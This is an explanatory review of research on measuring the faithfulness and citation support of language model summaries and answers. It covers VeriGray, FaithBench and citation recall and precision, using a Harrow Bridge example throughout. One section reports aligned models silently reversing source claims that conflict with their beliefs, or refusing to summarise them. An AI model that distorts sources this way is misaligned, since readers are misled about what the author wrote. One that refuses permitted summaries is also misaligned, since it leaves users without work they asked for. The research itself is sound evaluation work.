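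Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, measured both problems in answers to clinical questions. A language model wrote 222 questions based on four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. Fourteen models received the same guideline sections for each question and answered in two or three sentences. They had to attach a short word-for-word quote to every claim. Another model judged whether the quotes alone supported each claim fully, partially or not at all, or contradicted it.

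Most models copied quotes accurately, but the quotes often covered only part of the claim. Together, the fourteen models produced 7,049 claims with at least one accurate quote. The quotes fully supported 55% of these claims, partially supported 43% and gave no support to 1.7%. They contradicted only two claims. For Claude Opus 5, 37.8% of these claims had full support and 99.7% had at least partial support, so its result would go from poor to nearly perfect if partial support were accepted instead of applying the conjunctive rule.

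Of the 3,145 claims that had partial or no support, 2,725 (87%) were additions. In one, a model wrote that a patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. The quote covered the aspirin, the dose and the reason, but not the week.

The other 420 were overstatements. In 293 of them, the model made a recommendation stronger, for example by changing "should" to "must". In 115, it applied a statement to too many people, for example by extending advice for diabetic patients to everyone. In 12, it presented an association as a cause. Each claim counts under only one type, so a claim that both added and overstated something may not be counted as an overstatement.

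Two of the researchers checked 70 of the judge's verdicts on the degree of support and agreed with about 90% of them. They did not check how the judge classified the type of failure. Two other models that judged the same claims also found far more additions than overstatements, although one was noticeably stricter about what counted as full support.

Most of the additions probably had support in the guidelines. For 2,607 partially supported claims with an addition, a model searched the guideline sections for the missing point and found a passage for 94% of them. A program confirmed that the passages appeared in the guidelines, but the paper doesn't report that people checked whether they supplied the missing point. The original instructions had also asked for a "short" quote. When Zhang and colleagues asked instead for a quote that supported every point, the share of fully supported claims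 rose by an average of 11.3 percentage points.

The aspirin claim therefore fails if P is the quote, but may pass if P is the guideline section. Both verdicts are useful. A clinician who sees only the quote can't confirm the starting week without opening the guideline. An editor who wants to know whether the model made up the week should check the whole section.

The quotes fully supported longer claims less often, as the formula for the conjunctive rule predicts. They fully supported 59% of Claude Opus 5's claims of under 25 words, but 28% of those with 35 words or more. Length didn't fully explain the difference between the models, because GPT-5.4 did better than Claude Opus 5 at every length.

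An editor can often fix an addition by deleting it or finding another passage that supports it, but usually has to reword an overstatement. Splitting an overstated claim into parts doesn't help much, because no separate part of "patients must take the drug" contains the exaggeration.

Many overstatements come from dropping a qualifier, although dropping words is often harmless. A checker can ask whether the shorter statement could be false while the source is true. If inspectors found cracks in two cables, then they found cracks, so leaving out "in two cables" is safe. But shortening "The council approved the repairs, subject to a public vote" to "The council approved the repairs" could make readers think the decision was final. Words such as "most", "may", "if" and "in adults" need the same care because they often limit the source's claim.

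The line between an overstatement and a figure of speech is less clear. Masano and colleagues discuss a claim that the Great Fire of Meireki "burned down" Edo, now Tokyo. The evidence described it as the largest fire in Edo's history, which burned many houses and part of the castle. The claim is too strong if read literally, but fine as an ordinary way of describing a vast fire. The annotators disagreed about whether the support was full or inferential, and an editor couldn't tell from either label that the wording might be too strong.

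A statement can follow from its source and still mislead. "The Harrow Bridge closed in March 2025" is true according to the news item, but a traveller who reads only that sentence in October may take another route even though the bridge has reopened. A strict entailment test would pass the sentence. Rashkin and colleagues told annotators to reject output that misrepresents the source through misleading wording or missing context, so their method could fail it. That instruction protects readers better, but it requires the checker to judge what readers are likely to conclude.

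### Claims that something is absent

Claims that something is absent are difficult to check because there may be no passage to cite. *GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that drafts answers to legal questions and then audits each claim against the passage it cites. The audit labels each claim "supported", "partial", "unsupported" or, if it cites the wrong passage, "miscited".

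Only the whole document can support a claim that it doesn't cover a topic, unless the document mentions the omission itself. In one example, a user asks whether a marketing agreement between two companies covers the ownership of intellectual property. The draft says it doesn't and cites clause 9, which is about sharing revenue. The audit labels the claim "unsupported" because the clause is on a different topic. The label is correct, since clause 9 doesn't show what the rest of the agreement contains. But any other clause on an unrelated topic would fail for the same reason, and a clause on ownership would disprove the claim.

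Qian and colleagues call claims of absence an "edge case" that future labels should handle explicitly, but they don't report how often the audit gets such claims wrong. Their overall results suggest treating its labels with caution. Two legally trained annotators labelled 148 claims, and the researchers compared the audit's labels with those on which both annotators agreed. About 80% of the claims the audit flagged had a problem, and it flagged about 88% of the claims that had one. But it chose the same label as the annotators, out of four, for only 46% of claims. An "unsupported" label on a claim of absence is therefore a good reason to check the agreement, but only weak evidence that the claim is wrong.

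Checkers also need to distinguish between a document not mentioning something and that thing not existing or happening. "The news item mentions no injuries" is easy to confirm, because the item has only three sentences. But the item doesn't establish that "nobody was injured at the Harrow Bridge", since a reporter may have left injuries out. A source can support a claim like this if it states the absence directly or is complete. For example, a full catalogue of Dostoevsky's works would show that he didn't write *Fathers and Sons*.

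Completeness is a particular problem for systems that retrieve only parts of a document. In the tests by Qian and colleagues, every system received the eight passages that best matched the question. The marketing agreement has at least 15 clauses, each stored as a separate passage, so a system that read all eight passages perfectly still couldn't establish that the agreement leaves out intellectual property.

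## Summaries that draw on knowledge outside the source

According to sentence 3 of the Harrow Bridge summary, the bridge opened "during the Great Depression". This is true and anyone can quickly confirm it, but not from the news item alone. The sentence is faithful only if a checker may combine the news item with an outside fact.

### Earlier work on true additions

Maynez and colleagues distinguished two faults in summaries. *Intrinsic hallucinations* misuse information from the document. For example, an article described Sadiq Khan as a likely candidate for mayor of London, and a model called him the "former London mayor". *Extrinsic hallucinations* add information that a reader can't infer from the document, such as the year 2016 in a summary about Zac Goldsmith. Both kinds may still be true. An intrinsic hallucination might be true if, for example, an article mentioned Barack Obama and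 the office of US president without connecting them, and a journalist then wrote "President Obama".

By the strictest standard, the BBC's journalists did slightly worse than the best model. All three annotators marked at least one word as unsupported by the article in 76.9% of the journalists' one-sentence summaries and 73.1% of the model's. The journalists had written their sentences as introductions to the articles, so they often included facts that the rest of the article didn't repeat.

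Maynez and colleagues argued that a summary may include outside facts if they are true and improve the summary. A good sports report, for instance, draws on the writer's knowledge of the game. Accepting true additions raised the best model's share of acceptable summaries from 26.9% to 34.7%. Maynez and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had not agreed on whether summaries may include such facts.

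*Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) presents a system that checks each name or similar item in a summary. The system decides whether a reader could infer the item from the document and, if not, whether it is true anyway. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) still found little research that evaluated true additions to the source, although it acknowledged that they could improve summaries.

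*Know Your Audience* (2024), a study of plain-language summaries, treats adding correct information that isn't in the source as a less risky error than reversing the direction of a study's result, and one that takes less expertise to fix. That is reasonable once someone knows the information is correct, but finding out may take an expert.

### Strict and permissive standards

A strict standard checks a summary against the document alone. *Averaging Bias* (2026) uses such a standard for its judge model, which may call a sentence faithful only if the document directly supports or "trivially" entails every factual claim in it, and must reject the sentence if in doubt.

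Several benchmarks require the model to answer only from the source it is given. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) has 1,719 prompts, with instructions such as "Do not rely on external knowledge or sources." The second version, in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), keeps the same prompts and changes only the models that judge the answers. Vectara, which sells hallucination-detection software, tells models on its own leaderboard: "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge."

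The main argument for limiting a summary to what its source supports is that people read a summary to learn what a document contains. Adding a true fact from elsewhere can mislead them about that, even if the fact is informative. The limit also gives every checker the same evidence, whatever they already know.

This standard suits contracts, medical records and research results. In *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026), three models wrote 1,800 summaries of 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and the organisations that pay for treatment. Unsupported claims were the main type of failure for all three. If one of those summaries included a true finding from a different trial, an insurer could credit it to the wrong treatment.

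A permissive standard also allows ordinary knowledge. Its supporters can point out that everyone reads with such knowledge, and that a summary for newcomers often has to explain what the document's author took for granted. It suits news for a general audience and background explanations. A single summary may need both standards. A patient reading about a trial may need to know what a placebo is, even if the report never explains it, but the number of patients who recovered should come from the report.

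Neither standard has a precise boundary. Anyone applying the permissive one has to decide whose knowledge counts as ordinary, since some readers know the dates of the Great Depression and others don't. Applying the strict one requires deciding which inferences are trivial enough to allow. Taken literally, "Do not infer" would forbid a model to write that the Harrow Bridge was shut for six months, because a reader has to infer the duration from two dates.

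### FaithBench's "benign" and "questionable" labels

Annotators can label true additions separately and let each user decide whether to accept them. FaithBench, a 2025 benchmark of annotated summaries, took this approach. According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), FaithBench's annotators marked contradictory or unsupported content as "unwanted", content that the article lacked but world knowledge supported as "benign", and unclear cases as "questionable".

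Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, quote fuller definitions of benign and questionable content but object that these definitions are too subjective to apply consistently. In them, benign content is supported by world knowledge, common sense or logical reasoning, and a reader finds it "acceptable or welcomed". Content is questionable if its classification "may differ depending on whom you ask".

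"Benign" therefore combines two judgements, that a fact is true and that it is welcome. The length of the Harrow Bridge may be correct and still irritate a traveller who wants to know if the bridge is open. The mention of logical reasoning is also a problem, because it could make "shut for six months" a benign hallucination even though the news item entails it. "Questionable" indicates that people may disagree but not what they disagree about.

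Language models can still learn from human-annotated examples to roughly match how FaithBench's annotators separated consistent summaries from inconsistent ones. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* tested judges that received such examples, and OpenAI's o3-mini did best, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each of the two groups) of 84%. The test had only two verdicts, so it doesn't show whether a model can tell benign additions from questionable ones.

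### VeriGray's decision tree

Ding and colleagues replaced these labels with definitions based on entailment, and used the definitions to build VeriGray, a benchmark that labels each sentence of a summary. In the definitions, D is the document, E is outside knowledge and s is the sentence. The symbol ⊨ means "entails", ⊭ means "does not entail", ¬s means that s is false, and E ∪ D means outside knowledge and the document together.

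The annotator's decisions amount to four questions:

1. Does s convey any fact? If not, the label is *No-Fact*. An example is "Would you like to learn more?"
2. Does D entail s? If so, s is *Explicitly-Supported* or *Implicitly-Supported*, depending on how closely D matches it.
3. Does D entail that s is false? If so, s is *Contradicting*.
4. Do D and E together entail s? If so, s is *Out-Dependent*. If not, it is *Fabricated*.

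If a sentence has several plausible readings, the annotator answers the questions once for each. If the readings lead to different labels, the annotator keeps them all and marks the sentence *Ambiguous*. The table gives the formal conditions for the other labels, with examples from the benchmark.

| Label | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly-Supported | D ⊨ s, and D contains an equivalent of every event, relation and state in s | Both texts report that officials opened a jet's "black box" in Moscow on Friday. |
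| Implicitly-Supported | D ⊨ s, but s is not Explicitly-Supported | The summary notes that this is "not the first time" a championship has gone to a city without bidding. The document only describes an earlier case. |
| Contradicting | D ⊨ ¬s | The summary credits the fighter Conor McGregor with an eighth title defence. In the document, it is his opponent's. |
| Out-Dependent | D ⊭ s, and E ∪ D ⊨ s | The summary credits Jack Nicklaus with six Masters titles. The document mentions only green jackets. |
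| Fabricated | D ⊭ s, D ⊭ ¬s, and E ∪ D ⊭ s | In the summary, a golfer ties a record with two holes-in-one. In the document, the record is for five by all the players in a day. |

Under these definitions, the Depression sentence is Out-Dependent, and "shut for six months" is Implicitly-Supported. The label for "310 metres long" depends on the results of a search. VeriGray's annotators used Bing and had to cite a reliable web page for every Out-Dependent label, so in practice E consisted of what they could find. The sentence would be Out-Dependent if they found a page with the bridge's length and Fabricated if they didn't, even if the length were correct. The Fabricated category can therefore include true but obscure facts, which makes its name a harsh one.

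The Out-Dependent label is also broad. Its definition doesn't require the document to contribute anything, so a true remark about an unrelated bridge would get the same label as the sentence about the Depression. An editor would probably want to treat the two differently, since the sentence about the Depression helps to explain a date in the source.

### The green jacket, the Booker Prize and the "last" explosion

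Ding and colleagues criticise the "generic hearer" of Rashkin and colleagues using an example about Nicklaus. According to the source document, in 1963 he became the youngest person yet to wear a green jacket, and he received his sixth in 1986. A model summarised this as six wins at the Masters Tournament. To connect the two, a reader must know that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket. Golf followers may not notice that they are using this knowledge, but other readers will not see how the jackets support the claim.

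A second document describes "this year's shortlist" and says that it is the 46th year of the Booker Prize. The summary calls it the 2014 shortlist. The document doesn't say that the prize began in 1969, which makes 2014 the 46th year if 1969 is counted as the first. FaithBench's annotators all accepted the sentence as consistent with the document. Under VeriGray's rules it is Out-Dependent, because the date can't be worked out without knowing the year the prize began.

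The third document, about an explosion at a Chinese chemical plant, mentions "another explosion in July 2013". The summary adds that explosions have happened there before and that "the last one" was in July 2013. Two of FaithBench's three annotators marked this as questionable. Ding and colleagues label it Out-Dependent because a reader needs outside knowledge to tell whether the 2013 explosion was the most recent.

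That reason doesn't quite meet their own definition, which requires outside knowledge to confirm the sentence, not just to be needed for checking it. A search that finds no later explosion doesn't confirm the sentence, since the press may have missed one. Unless the annotators found a complete list or a page that called the 2013 explosion the most recent, the sentence is Fabricated under their definition. As with other claims that something is absent, one small word makes the summary's claim much stronger than the document's.

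### Where knowledge of language ends

Ding and colleagues exclude knowledge of language from E. They treat vocabulary, grammar, meaning and the conventions of ordinary communication as background that comes with every document. Without some exclusion of this kind, every sentence would depend on outside knowledge, even "The bridge closed".

Knowledge of language is hard to separate from knowledge of facts, because knowing a word often means knowing a fact. In Britain, a barrister who "takes silk" becomes a King's Counsel, a senior rank whose members wear silk gowns. Dictionaries list the phrase, so a summary that replaced it with "became a King's Counsel" would seem to need only knowledge of language. Golf writers use "green jacket" similarly, as another name for the Masters title. If enough people used the phrase that way, the Nicklaus sentence would move from Out-Dependent to Implicitly-Supported,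 even though neither the document nor the summary had changed.

Names raise the same problem. A reader who understands "the Great Depression" knows that it was an economic slump, and probably that it happened in the 1930s, but it is hard to say whether the date is part of the name's meaning or a fact about history. The Booker example suggests treating it as a fact about history, since "the 46th Booker Prize" also identifies a particular year.

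Conventions of communication are harder to fit into the framework. "Some of the cables were cracked" usually suggests that others were sound, but doesn't entail it. Ding and colleagues count knowledge of such conventions as part of the document, yet they define support as logical implication. Two annotators could therefore follow the definitions carefully and still disagree about whether the document supports a summary that says "not all the cables were cracked".

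A workable test is whether a competent speaker with no interest in the subject would understand the source the way the summary does. Such a speaker would still need a fact about golf to interpret "green jacket", but would need no outside knowledge to accept "shut" for "closed". The test won't settle every case, but it bases the boundary on a reader the publisher can describe.

### When the source conflicts with outside knowledge

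The framework also assumes that D and E don't contradict each other. The definitions need this assumption because, in classical logic, contradictory statements together entail every statement. For example, Thomas Germain claimed on his web page to be a hot-dog champion, but outside knowledge includes the fact that he invented the championship. Together, they entail both that the Harrow Bridge is 310 metres long and that it is 3,100 metres long. Any sentence that the page alone didn't entail would count as Out-Dependent.

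Real sources are often wrong, and models don't always report them as written. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested this with 940 pairs of documents. The two documents in each pair were the same except for one claim, which agreed with what models generally believe in one version and conflicted with it in the other. Both versions presented the claim as the conclusion of a large study. The researchers then measured

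FaithGap = FaithRate(confirming) − FaithRate(opposing),

where FaithRate is the share of summaries that reported the claim faithfully. Every aligned model, meaning one with further training to make it helpful and safe, had a positive gap when simply asked for a summary. The gaps ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest, because it faithfully reported only 66.7% of the claims that conflicted with its beliefs.

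Silently reversing a claim was a more harmful failure than refusing to summarize it. A reader notices a refusal and can go to the document, but a reversed claim leaves them believing the opposite of what its author wrote. On topics related to safety, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to write 46.6% of the summaries and silently reversed the claim in 1.3%. One version of Tulu 3, an open model, silently reversed it in 46.9%.

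Zahraei and colleagues argue that a summariser should report even a mistaken claim as written. They give the example of a clinical note, which should keep the symptoms a patient reported even if they conflict with medical knowledge, because a doctor may need to know exactly what the patient said. They accept a faithful summary followed by a separate disclaimer, which is a sensible compromise because it tells the reader both what the source claims and why they should doubt it.

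### Quotations and anonymous sources

Ding and colleagues treat a document's quotations and citations as reliable if their source is clear, a convention they take from reading academic papers. Suppose the Harrow Bridge item named the council's chief engineer as the source of a claim that the new cables would last 50 years. A summary could then state, "The new cables will last 50 years." If the item had credited the figure to an unnamed official, the summary would have to express uncertainty, or the claim would count as unsupported.

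The rule for anonymous sources protects readers well, but the rule for named sources is too lenient outside academic writing, because a named speaker can be mistaken or have an interest in the matter. One VeriGray document covers the shooting down of a Russian jet. Turkey says the jet ignored warnings to leave Turkish airspace, and Russia says it was in Syrian airspace when it was hit. Both governments are named sources, so the rule would let one summary state Turkey's account as fact and another state Russia's. Keeping the attribution "Turkey says" avoids this problem.

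Adding doubt can also distort a source. Zahraei and colleagues count it as a failure if a summary changes "confirmed" to "claims". Ding and colleagues instructed automatic detectors to accept a summary that is weaker or less certain than the document, but never one that is stronger. The stricter rule is better for readers, because "claims" invites a suspicion that the source gives no reason for. The looser rule is still logical, since anyone who has confirmed something has also claimed it.

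VeriGray also has a rule for notes that a model writes about its own summary, such as one model's explanation that it had left out an athlete's gold medal as irrelevant. Annotators labelled these notes No-Fact because they aren't part of the summary, even though they state facts.

### How much of a summary depends on outside knowledge

VeriGray contains 412 summaries with 2,044 sentences. The documents and some of the summaries come from FaithBench. Ding and colleagues generated the other summaries with GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B. Two graduate students who had published on trustworthy AI labelled the sentences and reviewed each other's work. Five language models then flagged labels that looked wrong, and the students made the final decisions.

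About 74% of the sentences were faithful, and most of those (61% of the total) were Explicitly-Supported. About 15% were unfaithful, mostly Fabricated. Another 9% were Out-Dependent, and fewer than 1% were Ambiguous. A permissive checker would therefore reject about 15% of the sentences, and a strict one about 24%.

The choice of standard matters more for some models than for others. GPT-5's failure rate is about 6% under a permissive standard, which counts only unfaithful sentences, but could reach 22% under a strict one, because a further 16% of its sentences were Out-Dependent or Ambiguous. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, had the fewest unfaithful sentences, at 3%, and Qwen3-8B had the most, at 32%.

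The instructions told every model to stick to answers provided "solely by the text in the passage". The Out-Dependent sentences broke this instruction, so telling a model to ignore what it knows clearly isn't enough. These shares probably overstate the problem for ordinary summaries, though, because FaithBench's creators chose articles with summaries that automatic detectors often disagreed about.

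All these rates describe models available in 2025. Late that year, Vectara published results for some slightly newer models, based on more than 7,700 articles. It reported hallucinations in 13.6% of summaries by Gemini 3 Pro, in more than 10% of those by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in 3.3% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a much smaller model.

Vectara's figure for GPT-5 is a percentage of whole summaries, so it can't be compared directly with VeriGray's 6% of sentences. The average VeriGray summary has five sentences. If each has a 6% chance of being unfaithful, the chance that at least one is unfaithful is 1 − 0.94⁵, or about 27%. Treating the sentences as independent is reasonable because Ding and colleagues found that an error in one sentence barely affected the chance of an error in the next. The 27% still isn't directly comparable with Vectara's figure, because the articles and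 instructions differ, and software scored Vectara's summaries while people labelled VeriGray's.

### What automatic detectors missed

Ding and colleagues first tested whether detectors could separate faithful sentences from unfaithful ones. They left out the Out-Dependent, Ambiguous and No-Fact sentences. In the table, recall is the share of unfaithful sentences that a detector flagged, and precision is the share of flagged sentences that were unfaithful. All figures are percentages.

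| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with retrieval | 83.6 | 72.0 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5 | 82.5 | 71.0 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.3 | 64.7 | 68.1 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 60.8 | 25.7 | 55.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.4 | 21.3 | 90.1 |

Even GPT-5 missed more than a quarter of the unfaithful sentences. MiniCheck, a small model trained for this kind of checking, missed about three quarters. DeepSeek-V3 rarely flagged faithful sentences but missed most of the unfaithful ones. GPT-5's result may slightly overstate its accuracy, because it was one of the five models that had flagged possible mistakes in the labels.

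When the detectors had to use VeriGray's full set of labels, they found few of the Out-Dependent sentences and labeled most of the ones they missed as faithful. Ding and colleagues suggest that the detectors filled the gaps from memory without detecting that the information wasn't in the document. A golf fan checking the Nicklaus summary could easily make the same mistake.

Giving GPT-5 three retrieved passages of outside text for each sentence made its Out-Dependent labels much more precise, but the model still missed most of the sentences that deserved the label. The test was also easier than a real search, because the passages came from web pages that the annotators had saved while labelling Out-Dependent sentences. That collection was small and already contained much of the relevant evidence.

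The detectors were more useful for finding sentences that needed no further checking. Ding and colleagues found that GPT-5 with retrieval labelled more than 60% of sentences Explicitly-Supported, and that fewer than 4% of those were unfaithful. In a report of 100 sentences, an editor could skip about 60 and concentrate on the other 40, at the risk of missing two or three errors.

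## Citations in answers and research reports

The Harrow Bridge summary came with its source, so the checker only had to decide what that source supports, but a chatbot that searches the web chooses its own sources. It may cite a page that doesn't support the sentence, add pages that contribute nothing, or give no source. *Deep research* agents, which run many searches and write a long report, may draw on hundreds of pages.

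### Citation recall and precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang measure an answer's citations in two ways. *Citation recall* is the share of statements needing support that are fully supported by their citations. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. An answer that cited every page on the web after each sentence would have high recall but very low precision.

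The formula for precision is

precision = (F + J) / N,

where N is the number of citations in the answer, F is the number that fully support their statement by themselves, and J is the number that contribute to *joint support*. Joint support means that no single cited page fully supports the statement, but the pages do so together. Annotators judge this by imagining that someone has merged the pages into one.

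Suppose a chatbot gives this invented answer about the Harrow Bridge, with four citations.

| Sentence | Pages cited | What the pages support |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge closed in March 2025 and reopened in September. | A council notice and a local news report | The notice covers only the closure, and the report covers only the reopening |
| The council approved repairs costing £4.2 million. | The council's minutes and a page on the bridge's history | The minutes support the whole sentence, and the history page doesn't mention repairs |
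| The bridge is 310 metres long. | None | Nothing |

The citations fully support two of the three sentences, so recall is 2/3, or 67%. The minutes support their sentence on their own (F = 1), and the notice and the news report support theirs together (J = 2). Precision is therefore 3/4, or 75%.

Small changes can have odd effects on precision. If the news report had also given the closing date, it would support the first sentence on its own. The council notice would then stop counting and precision would fall to 2/4, even though the reader would have better evidence. If instead the first sentence had also mentioned a new footpath that neither page covers, both of its citations would stop counting, and recall would fall to 1/3 and precision to 1/4.

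Another benchmark, which Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) examine in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, counts any citation that at least partly supports its claim. Under that rule, the footpath would leave precision at 75%. Two studies can therefore report very different "citation precision" for the same answer.

Recall depends on which statements are counted as needing support. Liu, Zhang and Liang include every statement about the outside world, even "The sky is blue", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. Their guidelines also include the opinion "Thanksgiving dinners usually taste bad", so an answer can lose recall for failing to support a statement that no evidence could settle.

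### Results from 2023 and 2026

Liu, Zhang and Liang put 1,450 questions to each of four search chatbots in early 2023. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. One weak system lowered the first figure considerably.

| System | Citation recall (%) | Citation precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| perplexity.ai | 68.7 | 72.7 |
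| NeevaAI | 67.6 | 72.0 |
| Bing Chat | 58.7 | 89.5 |
| YouChat | 11.1 | 63.6 |

Without YouChat, average recall would have been 65%. Bing Chat had the highest precision partly because it copied or closely paraphrased its sources. For example, when it was asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution that its citations supported but that didn't answer the question.

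Annotators rated Bing Chat's answers the least useful and YouChat's the most useful. Across the four systems, citation precision and perceived usefulness had a correlation of −0.96. Four systems are too few to establish a general rule, but the result is a good reason not to use readers' approval to measure citation quality.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models research 130 questions, then used another model to judge whether each cited page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the judge found that the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of claim-citation pairs. A working link to a relevant page is therefore weak evidence that the page supports the claim.

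Newer models were not always better. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77% on the support test, while its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 54%.

These percentages are closer to precision than to recall, because a sentence without a citation creates no pair to test. They are also stricter than the 2023 precision figures, because Onweller and colleagues judge each pair separately and describe no step for checking whether sources support a sentence jointly. In the Harrow Bridge answer, the council notice and the news report would probably both fail, so one pair in four would pass, instead of a precision of 75%.

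In a further test, Onweller and colleagues varied how many times two models could use their search tools. As the number of uses rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported pairs fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's share dropped to 46% with 10 uses, changed fairly little up to 100, then dropped again. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models mix up facts from different pages when they have too many to combine. The links and topics stayed good throughout, which fits that explanation.

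Recall also remains low in some research agents. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading open-source agents on 20 research questions and found recall of 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model. The questions, systems and judges all differ from those of 2023, so the figures don't show whether citations have improved.

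### Which words a citation covers

In "Cups can be made of glass or plastic", a citation after "glass" and another after "plastic" clearly support different claims. A single citation at the end of a paragraph is harder to interpret because it may cover only the last sentence or everything before it, and researchers have adopted different rules for deciding which.

One of these rules comes from *VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026), a method for checking answers to veterinary questions. Another comes from *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares research reports and checks selected claims that could affect the comparison.

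| Study | Text that a citation covers | Statements without a citation | Pages that the checker can't open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zhang and Liang | The sentence it appears in | Unsupported | Annotators mark them as not accessible |
| Onweller and colleagues | Its sentence and the uncited sentences before it in the passage | Not scored | They fail the link test |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Whatever a model judges it to cover | Unsupported, if they need a citation | The checker uses the copy the agent retrieved |
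| Kartáč and colleagues | The text back to the previous citation or blank line | Unsupported | The checker reads excerpts supplied with the answer |
| Wu and colleagues | Whatever its position and context suggest | Marked "not cited" | Marked as insufficient material |

A citation score can depend more on the scoring rule than on the source. Suppose a paragraph has three sentences and one citation at the end, and the cited page supports all three sentences. Liu, Zhang and Liang would give the paragraph a recall of 1/3 because two sentences have no citation. Onweller and colleagues would pair each sentence with the cited page, and all three pairs would pass.

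If the page supported only the last sentence, Liu, Zhang and Liang would still give a recall of 1/3 and a precision of 100%, the same scores as for the well-sourced paragraph. Onweller and colleagues would now pass only one pair in three. Their rule distinguishes the two paragraphs, but it assumes that the writer meant the citation to cover everything before it.

Wu and colleagues' rule is the most cautious. Their judge model must first determine whether the citation's position ties it to the claim, and record any uncertainty. This suits a careful check of a few claims better than a large benchmark, which needs the rule to produce the same score each time.

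### Long, paywalled and missing pages

A citation to a 200-page report may be correct and still take an hour to confirm. Liu, Zhang and Liang asked annotators to copy out the fewest sentences that justified their verdict, which lets a second person check the verdict quickly. Software can also miss the right passage. Onweller and colleagues used a relevance test that covered only the first 5,000 characters of a page, so it could reject a long page with the relevant part near the end.

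Some systems supply an excerpt with each citation, which saves the reader from searching, but the excerpt also has to be checked. Kartáč and colleagues had six models answer veterinary questions and supply excerpts from biomedical articles. The share of valid excerpts ranged from 93% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 42% for Mistral Small 4. In *Verifiable by Construction*, many of the quotes from American medical guidelines were accurate but too short.

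Paywalls are common in research. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) tested seven research agents on finding older papers about how calcium binds to a protein in heart muscle. Of the real papers the agents cited, 37% were closed or behind a paywall. A checker without a subscription may see only the abstract of such a paper, and so may the agent that cited it.

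How a checker treats pages it can't open can change the score considerably. Suppose an answer has ten citations. Five support their statements, one doesn't, and the checker can't open the other four. Precision is 50% if the four count as failures and 83% if the checker leaves them out. The benchmark that Hwang and colleagues examined allows half credit when only a source's title is available, which could bring the score to 70%. The true figure could be anywhere from 50% to 90%, so the report should give the number of pages the checker couldn't open.

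Wu and colleagues instructed their judge model not to treat a failed download as a contradiction. When they reviewed its judgments, they found cases where it had still lowered a report's score because a source was inaccessible.

Web pages also change or disappear between the answer and the check. Hirsch and colleagues avoid this by using the copies each agent retrieved. This is the fairest way to judge the agent, since it couldn't have known that a newspaper would later correct an article. But a reader who follows the link today sees the current page, so a publisher also needs to know whether that page still supports the claim. A complete record would include the date and text of the page the agent read.

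### When a different source supports the claim

Suppose the history page cited elsewhere in the Harrow Bridge answer gives the bridge's length as 310 metres. The figure would then be correct and supported, but the sentence stating it would still fail because it has no citation of its own. A reader who wanted to confirm the length would have to open all four pages or search again.

Wu and colleagues record two verdicts for cases like this. The *citation* verdict uses only the pages cited for the claim. The *fact* verdict may also use pages the checker finds in a new search. Each verdict can be supported, partly supported, contradicted or undecided for lack of material. The checker settles the citation verdict before the new search and can't revise it afterwards, even if the search finds a source that supports the claim.

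One of their cases is a report by Google's Gemini on removing alcohol from wine. The report described a spinning cone column, gave two ranges of operating temperatures and stated that the process recovered all the wine's aroma. The study it cited was about GoLo, a different technology with no moving parts and different operating conditions, so the citation did not support the description. The temperatures might still be right for a spinning cone column, but an editor would need another source to check them.

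The two verdicts call for different corrections. If other sources support the claim but the cited one doesn't, the editor can replace the citation. If the cited source supports the claim but better evidence contradicts it, the editor has to change the sentence.

Sources that copy one another create the opposite problem, because their citations pass too easily. Two news sites might reprint the council's press release about the Harrow Bridge, including its mistaken cost of £2.4 million. An answer that cites both sites for that figure would have two fully supporting citations, although both depend on the same mistake. Recall and precision can't detect this. A checker has to look for shared wording or errors, or a credit to the same original, and then judge the original.

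### Agreement between people and models

People agree fairly well on whether a citation supports a statement. In the 2023 study, pairs of annotators gave the same verdict 82% of the time, uncorrected for chance. They agreed 95% of the time on whether a sentence needed support.

Models now do most of this judging, so Hwang and colleagues compared one model's judgments with people's. They gave 15 researchers with expertise in AI and language technology 80 claims from AI-written reports, along with excerpts from the cited sources. The researchers could mark a claim as fully supported only if the sources backed every aspect of it. They agreed with the model on 69% of the claims. When judging whether an individual citation supported its claim, they agreed with it 75% of the time.

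The model and the researcher disagreed on 31% of claims. In 85% of those disagreements, the model accepted a claim as fully supported and the researcher did not. The model was therefore more lenient on about 26% of all claims and stricter on about 5%, so it would report a recall roughly 22 percentage points higher than the researchers would. Because most of these errors go in the same direction, they mostly would not cancel out over a long report.

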